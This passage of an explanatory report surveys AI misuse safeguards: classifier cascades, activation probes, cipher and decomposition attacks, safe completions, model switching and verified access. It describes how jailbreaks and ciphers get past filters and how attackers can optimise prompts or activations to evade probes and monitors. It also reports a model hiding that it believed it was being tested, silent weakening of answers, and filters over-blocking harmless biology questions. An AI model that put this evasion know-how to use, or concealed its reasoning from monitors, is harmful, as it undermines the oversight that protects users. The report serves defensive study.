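But two is a small number. If the designs had been equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have done at least this well by chance about one time in four. The designs also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much.

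### Escalating instead of refusing

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older pair because a larger model now read every response. To reduce this, the researchers used the cascade that sent only about 10% of exchanges to its larger classifier. If a light check takes one unit of computing and a full check takes three, then 100 exchanges take 100 + (10 × 3) = 130 units, compared with 300 if every exchange got a full check.

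Because a flag led to a second check rather than a refusal, the researchers could set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own red-teaming. The system refused only 0.036% of real traffic, and about one in 280 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

The second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one misses, because it never receives that exchange. Even so, testers found only five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as with the exchange classifier alone. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

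But experts working outside the bounty programme did break this version. According to a footnote in the paper, they found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on most questions in a domain, after substantial effort and with automated tools. A good result against bounty hunters is therefore weak evidence that this version would withstand a well-equipped team.

### How an activation probe works

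The next version replaced the light classifier with an activation probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. The model uses these numbers to generate its next words and then normally discards them. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

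z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each a is an activation, each w is the weight the probe has learned for it, and b is a constant. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b was −1. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of harm would be about 0.82.

Real probes use far more activations but still need very little computation, because the model has already calculated those activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Google model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

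A single word can produce a high score for an innocent reason, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens during training:

average at token t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If "kill" scores 8 and the other 15 tokens each score −4, the average is −3.25. The probability of harm is then about 0.04, compared with over 0.99 for "kill" alone. In use, the probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, which has a similar effect and requires storing only one number.

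Training was also difficult because each example had a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe had to score every token. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that text as harmless. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe's score was highest. The probe could then give low scores at the start of a harmful example, but a high score anywhere in a harmless one brought a large penalty.

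Researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, although it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. These attacks came from existing data, so nobody had designed them to evade the probe.

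### The final system

In the final system, a probe monitors all exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides by weighting the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The table compares the four designs and gives each one's compute relative to the first.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Computing | Real traffic refused |
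|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

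The three newer designs together had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they had been no harder to break than the older one, a gap this large would have occurred by chance less than one time in 20. The combined result is better evidence than any single comparison, though the questions and bounty rules changed between tests, and vulnerabilities found by the same tester may be related.

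Most of the reduction in refusals probably came from changes other than the new design, such as the way Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. But when they built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

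Later attacks have been stronger. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an automated attack got past a deployed Anthropic exchange classifier almost every time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company reached its goal of building a red-teaming method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. The company compared the method with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. A new design that withstands 1,700 hours of human attacks would now face a harder test from the company's own method.

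### Google's probes for Gemini

A probe can also work as an input filter if it reads only the activations that the prompt produces. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

Their main difficulty was long prompts. If a simple probe averages its scores over a whole prompt, a short harmful request barely changes the average when the prompt is huge. A perplexity filter without a sliding window has the same weakness. The researchers selected a probe that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the text.

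| | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The selected probe matched Flash on short attacks and did better on long ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse when another model had rewritten the request as part of a story. The researchers used a judging model to check that these stories led to harmful responses, so a classifier that also read the response might have caught many of them.

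Google's cascade relies more on the probe alone than Anthropic's does. The probe passes prompts with very low scores and blocks those with very high scores, and only the uncertain ones go to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower estimated error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. Blocking obvious attacks with the probe saves compute, but a harmless prompt that gets a very high score is blocked without a second check.

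Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Can a probe detect a request in cipher?

A probe can detect an enciphered request if the model can decode it, and otherwise does little better than guessing. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) tested this with five ciphers and a small Llama model. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

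At first the model could not read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC was about 60%. After the researchers trained the model to use the ciphers, the AUROC rose to 98.85%, close to the 99.90% for plain text. Since the probe was unchanged, the improvement must have come from the change in the model.

Probing the target model's internal activity addresses the capability gap because the probe uses whatever the model has decoded. The probe will probably miss a request that the model can't decode, but the model usually can't help with such a request either. If the model decodes a cipher only while writing its reply, the probe may detect little while the model reads the prompt, which is a reason to keep the probe running during the response.

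The probe itself may still need examples of disguised text. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, studied fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model further on their own data. An attacker can use such a service to teach the model a cipher and then send harmful requests in it. The researchers tested four kinds of monitor on harmful prompts in seven ciphers:

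| Monitor | Share caught, depending on the cipher |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% to 0.2% |
| A Claude model told to look for hidden messages | 46% to 100% |
| The fine-tuned model itself, told to check the prompt for harm | 87% to 100% |
| Probe | 97% to 100% |

Three of the ciphers were absent from the probe's training, and it still caught at least 97% of the prompts in each. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, but adding one family of ciphers to its training greatly improved it.

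The benchmark contains no harmless prompts in cipher, so the probe may have learned partly to recognise ciphers rather than harm. If so, it would also flag a student's cryptography exercise. The result from He and colleagues is better evidence that a probe can respond to the decoded meaning, because their probe detected so little in the same ciphers before the model could read them.

### A direction for harmful intent

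Such simple probes may work because models represent harmful requests in a consistent way. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for this pattern in 12 small open models from four families. The simplest method averaged the activations for 100 harmful prompts and subtracted the average for 100 harmless ones. The result is a direction in activation space, and a prompt scores higher the further its activations point that way.

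A refined version of this method had an average AUROC of 98.2% and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts when it flagged 1% of harmless ones. Perplexity caught fewer than 5% at the same false positive rate. The direction worked almost equally well in models with their refusal mechanism removed. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so there is still a signal for a probe to detect after a jailbreak or further training has stopped the model from refusing.

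These were clean English prompts without jailbreaks, and the models had at most 1.3 billion parameters in the main tests. Llorente-Saguer also had to remove the final punctuation from every prompt, because the harmful prompts from AdvBench all ended in a full stop and most of the harmless prompts didn't. A program that checked only for a full stop could have separated them almost perfectly.

Probes can also pick up less obvious shortcuts. He et al. found that existing probes often flagged harmless biology questions because of a few sensitive terms. Averaging over 16 tokens helps when a sentence contains one misleading word, but not when it contains several. Their method trains the probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, so that one suspicious phrase isn't enough to produce a high score. It also penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a false positive rate of 1%,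 the resulting probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than earlier probes of this kind. Long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms.

Single neurons, the individual units inside a model, can also detect harmful text without any labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that these neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers.

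### High scores can hide poor detection

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful. Suppose a test has 100 harmless prompts, and every attack scores higher than 95 of them but lower than the other five. The AUROC is 95%. The detector catches every attack if the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, but it catches none if the limit is 1%.

Tehabsim and colleagues found this pattern in real detectors in November 2026. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal activity, including a linear probe, on 12 kinds of jailbreak and four open models. The best average AUROC across the 12 kinds was 96.2%. But with thresholds set to flag 1% of real users' harmless prompts, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

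For jailbreaks that add an optimised string to a request, a small change in how many harmless prompts a detector flags can greatly change how many attacks it catches. On Llama 2, a detector caught 11.4% of these attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of the attacks when it flagged 7.6%. On Llama 3, the same detector caught only 0.2% at about the same false-positive rate, even though its AUROC for these attacks was 91.8%.

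Adding similar attacks to the detector's reference examples fixed this gap on Llama 3, raising the catch rate from 0.2% to 100%. But the average catch rate for the other 11 kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, Mistral, the same change made detection worse for both this attack and the others.

The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the linear probe was trained on only 1,600 prompts, so Anthropic's larger system may do much better. The criticism applies mainly to how researchers report results. An operator needs to know what share of each kind of attack a detector catches at a false positive rate its users can accept. Cunningham and colleagues partly meet this standard, since they calibrated their designs on real conversations and reported refusals on real traffic.

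A simple form filter that measures perplexity over a sliding window caught all the attacks with optimised strings on three of the four models, at a false positive rate of about 1%. The internal detectors caught almost none of these attacks. The filter did poorly on fluent attacks, as expected. An operator could run the filter alongside the internal detectors and escalate a prompt if either flags it.

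### Evading a probe

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than a model's final output, because an attacker would have to change what happens inside the model. The optimised strings suggest that an attack can do this by accident. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed such strings from 850 harmful requests, the share that one detector caught on Llama 3 rose from 0.7% to 96.9%. The strings came from an existing attack, so nobody had written them to evade this detector.

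An attacker who targets the detector can do more. Tehabsim et al. cite earlier work in which attackers optimised a model's internal activity to evade this kind of monitor. Youstra et al. and He et al. both acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. Someone who can run the model on their own computer can search for prompts that keep the probe's score low. A customer of a commercial chatbot sees only replies and refusals, which makes the search slower but not impossible.

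How much a probe's failure matters also depends on whether the model represents harm in more than one way. Youstra and colleagues trained a probe, removed the direction it used and trained another on what remained. They could repeat this about 100 times before detection got noticeably worse. In four of the small models Llorente-Saguer tested, removing one direction lowered the average AUROC to about 60%. The two studies used different models and read their activations in different ways, so the results may not conflict. If large models do have many such directions, an operator could run several probes that use different ones, and a prompt that evades one probe would not necessarily evade the others.

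### Access to the model

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. A business that sends its customers' questions to another company's model usually receives only text, so it has to use a separate guard model or rely on the supplier's probes. An exchange classifier avoids this limitation because it needs only the prompt and the response.

A probe may also stop working when the developer trains the model further. Llorente-Saguer used directions found in models with no safety training to detect harmful prompts in the versions trained to follow instructions. In three model families, the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by at most seven percentage points. In the fourth, Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. A new direction from the updated model restored performance. Retraining a probe takes little computation, but the operator has to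 test the probe after each model update to know whether to retrain it.

### Translating activity into text

A probe gives a score but doesn't show what the model has understood. Some newer tools try to translate activations into sentences that a person or another program can read. For a request in cipher, such a tool might produce the sentence "The user is asking about a full disk," which an ordinary intent classifier could then judge.

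*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of a model. The first copy turns activations into a description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from it. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

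The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description could help the second copy reconstruct the activations and still mislead a human reader. If a classifier then judged the request by that description, it could block a harmless question or pass a harmful one.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read internal activity.

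## What if the text does not reveal the purpose?

A filter can interpret a request correctly and still fail to identify the sender's purpose. Harmless and harmful users may send the same words, some users lie about their purpose, and a harmful task can consist of parts that are each harmless. Because interpreting the text better doesn't solve these problems, developers have looked for other evidence, such as what an answer would enable, who is asking and what else the account has sent.

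### The same question from two people

Security staff test their own systems with the methods that intruders use, so a defender and an attacker may ask the same question word for word. Biology also has "dual-use" requests, which can serve good or bad ends. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

Suppose 10,000 people send the same security question and ten of them are attackers. A filter that has only the text can answer everyone, including the ten attackers, or refuse everyone, including the 9,990 harmless users. Refusing at random would block about the same share of attackers as of harmless users.

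When 9,990 harmless users and 10 attackers send the same request, refusing everyone is worthwhile only if answering one attacker does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing one harmless user. That could be true of a question about growing a dangerous virus, but probably not of one about how thieves usually steal cars.

When the purpose of a request is unclear, small changes in wording can determine whether a model answers it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 handled two versions of a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model fully answered one version and refused the other, which asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

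### Claims that cost nothing to type

A user can add a reassuring detail, such as a job in security, but a filter can't check it. If 2,000 of the harmless users mentioned such a job and none of the attackers did, the filter could safely answer those 2,000. But once attackers learned that the claim works, all ten could make it too. The filter would then answer every attacker and still refuse the 7,990 harmless users who didn't mention a job.

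A user's claim about their purpose loses most of its value as evidence once access depends on it. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers already disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research.

A stated harmful purpose is better evidence, because people have little reason to invent one outside jokes and fiction. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

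### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Someone can also divide a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call these "mosaic prompts" in *Position*, a later version of their paper on undecidability. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. Ordinary software needs many of the same functions, so a programmer could have a good reason to ask for any one of them.

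When a task is split across several messages, judging form doesn't help, because each message can be in plain English. Judging the intent of each message separately doesn't help either, because no single message contains the whole task. The exchange classifier can catch fragments scattered within one prompt because that prompt contains all of them.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can do much better. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this on 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to 13 requests, and a similar number of harmless ones. They set thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

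| What the monitor read | What it judged | Harmful tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current message | The model's action | 78% |
| The whole conversation | The model's current action | 94% |
| The whole conversation | The combined purpose of the requests | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the added context. But these monitors also read the model's replies, which an input filter doesn't have when the first request arrives. A language model wrote the replies, and Pramod and colleagues say their results don't show how well the monitors would withstand a deliberate attacker. Zhao and colleagues' intent analyser also read whole conversations but barely reduced the success of one attack that works over several messages.

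The monitors often flagged a conversation too early. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the model's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The monitor that judged the combined purpose gave a well-timed flag in only 17% of harmful conversations, and the best monitor did so in 50%. However, many of the early flags were on the user's message just before the first harmful step. An input filter should stop the request at that point, so the 17% understates how useful such a monitor could be as a filter.

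### Judging what the answer would enable

OpenAI handles dual-use requests by training the target model to limit what it reveals rather than judge whether the user is good or bad. Yuan and colleagues call this safe-completion training, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5.

The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then practises on many prompts, and two grading models score each reply from 0 to 1:

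Reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives it a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. For the firework question, GPT-5 withheld the figures but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

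The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare this method with refusal training. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3. An automated grader rated the safe-completion version safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

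People also rated replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names:

| | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

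The automated helpfulness scores are harder to interpret. On malicious prompts, safe-completion training raised the smaller model's score by more than one point on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal scored 1 and a reply with safety advice scored 2, so a model could gain a point by adding safety advice to its refusals.

Safe completions reduce the need to guess a user's purpose, but they have drawbacks. A licensed firework technician gets the same general answer as everyone else. Users can still split a harmful task into several requests, because a model that judges each answer on its own can approve every part. And the model can give a safe overview only if the input filter lets the doubtful request through.

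### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Anthropic also avoids refusing many doubtful requests outright, but it does so by passing them from Fable 5 to a weaker Claude model. In June 2026, it reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The 5% figure counts sessions rather than requests and includes harmful requests that the classifiers correctly flagged, so it is not a false positive rate. It also averages over people who use the model for very different things. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that routine defensive terms triggered the switch far more often than that figure suggested.

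An outside test shows that the burden of false positives can fall unevenly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, before Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
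| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Maths, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 of 60 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answered all 120 questions, so users switched to it could still have got help. But in the test, which used Anthropic's coding tool, the blocked questions produced errors. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

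Anthropic has since narrowed its safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5, partly because the newer model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, still go to a weaker model.

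Answering with a weaker model removes only the help that a stronger one would have added. A student asking about natural selection loses little, since both models can explain it, but a researcher with a difficult problem can lose a great deal. The switch also does little to stop an attacker whose task the weaker model can do. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones.

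Users also need to know when a switch happens. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers and developers objected when they learned that Fable 5 would weaken its answers about advanced AI development without telling users. Someone who gets a poor answer without a notice may assume it is the model's best. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists a narrow set of these requests among those that cause a visible switch.

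The same help page says that a file or search result can trigger a block even if the user's own message is harmless. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user changes it back. If they do, the original request may trigger the classifier again.

### Checking who is asking

Verified access gives a filter evidence that isn't in the text. The company checks a user's stated profession and relaxes some safeguards for the people it approves.

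Suppose the service in the earlier example answers only verified users. If 6,000 of the harmless users and one of the ten attackers get verified, the service refuses the other nine attackers, but also 3,990 harmless users. This is far better than giving everyone the same verdict, but it works only if most harmless users can get verified and most attackers can't.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes:

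| Programme | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access | Security teams and individuals, including independent researchers | Malware analysis, incident response and checking vulnerabilities |
| The same programme, Red Team Access | Approved security professionals | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved life science professionals | Professional biology research and development |
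| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified security professionals and teams | Defensive work with fewer restrictions |

Anthropic lets users apply for access to high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but the standard application doesn't unlock uses that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic says people without approval can still ask for help with reviewing code, fixing known problems and finding vulnerabilities in their own source code.

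OpenAI has expanded its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and SecurityBrief UK reports that access depends on how people use the system as well as who they are. OpenAI's stricter terms for the programme's government version limit it to authorised defensive work for approved government purposes, and forbid users to resell access or use it for general corporate security.

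For some users, the process is quick. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked by Anthropic's safeguards and getting approval for dual-use security work a few days after registering. Others have to wait or can't join. At launch, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic said its life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants, while other biology and chemistry researchers still had to use weaker models.

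Identity is also an imperfect guide to intent. A self-taught student may have a harmless purpose but no employer to confirm it. An approved employee can misuse access, and a thief can steal an approved user's account, so a company that relies on verification still needs to monitor how approved users behave.

### Watching accounts over time

A company can combine weak evidence from many requests, even when no single request justifies a refusal. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this across accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups similar requests from different users. When enough suspicious requests accumulate in a group, a language model reviews them together.

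They tested it on cyberattacks that attackers had divided among several accounts and mixed with harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary, one conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary, one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
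| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

A campaign counted as caught if the monitor stopped at least one harmful request, so the attacker may already have some of the answers. The monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

When testers instead divided a task within a single conversation, the monitor caught all 29 attempts. Linking requests across accounts is much harder. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten policies for cases where a service can't tell which accounts belong together. None stopped divided tasks while keeping wrongly blocked requests within strict limits, such as 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces.

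Better identity checks would help link accounts but would reduce access and privacy. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Anthropic began to keep all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. It says it doesn't train models on this data and that it logs all human access to it.

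Some customers can't accept those terms. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the retention rule. Verification has also excluded some organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its security programme, said that organisations were not eligible if Anthropic did not keep their data.

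Anthropic's answer is to store the data in the customer's own cloud account and, by default, leave any human review to the customer. That protects a business from having Anthropic's staff read its conversations, but it doesn't protect employees in the same way, because their own company may now review their conversations. Keeping each customer's data separate could also make it harder to detect a task split among several customers.

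### When the conversation settles the matter

The case for judging intent is that most requests are less ambiguous than the hardest examples. A filter would flag a question about giraffes only if it reacted to the whole subject of biology. The August update removed most biology switches without checking anyone's identity. Much of what the earlier version blocked must therefore have contained enough information to distinguish it from risky research.

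Earlier messages often indicate a question's purpose when its text does not. If a developer who has spent an hour fixing a server asks how an intruder got in, the logs and code in the conversation make a defensive purpose likely. An attacker could copy such material, but doing so takes more effort than claiming a job title, and inconsistencies may expose the deception.

Context can greatly reduce the number of harmless people a service refuses, even if some attackers fake it. Suppose that in 9,000 of the earlier example's 10,000 conversations, the previous messages suggest ordinary work, though two of the ten attackers have faked this. The other 1,000 include the remaining eight attackers. Suppose also that refusing a harmless user does one unit of harm and answering an attacker does 1,000.

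| Policy | Attackers answered | Harmless users refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Refuse only where context doesn't suggest ordinary work | 2 | 992 | 2,992 |

When the service has no context, refusing everyone is barely better than answering everyone, but with context it can stop eight of the ten attackers and still answer about 90% of the harmless users.

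The result changes if one answer could do much more damage. If answering an attacker caused 10,000 units of harm, the policy that uses context would cause 20,992 units in total, about twice as much as refusing everyone. A company that fears a catastrophe from a single answer may therefore refuse many harmless users even when context would show that most of them are harmless, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5.
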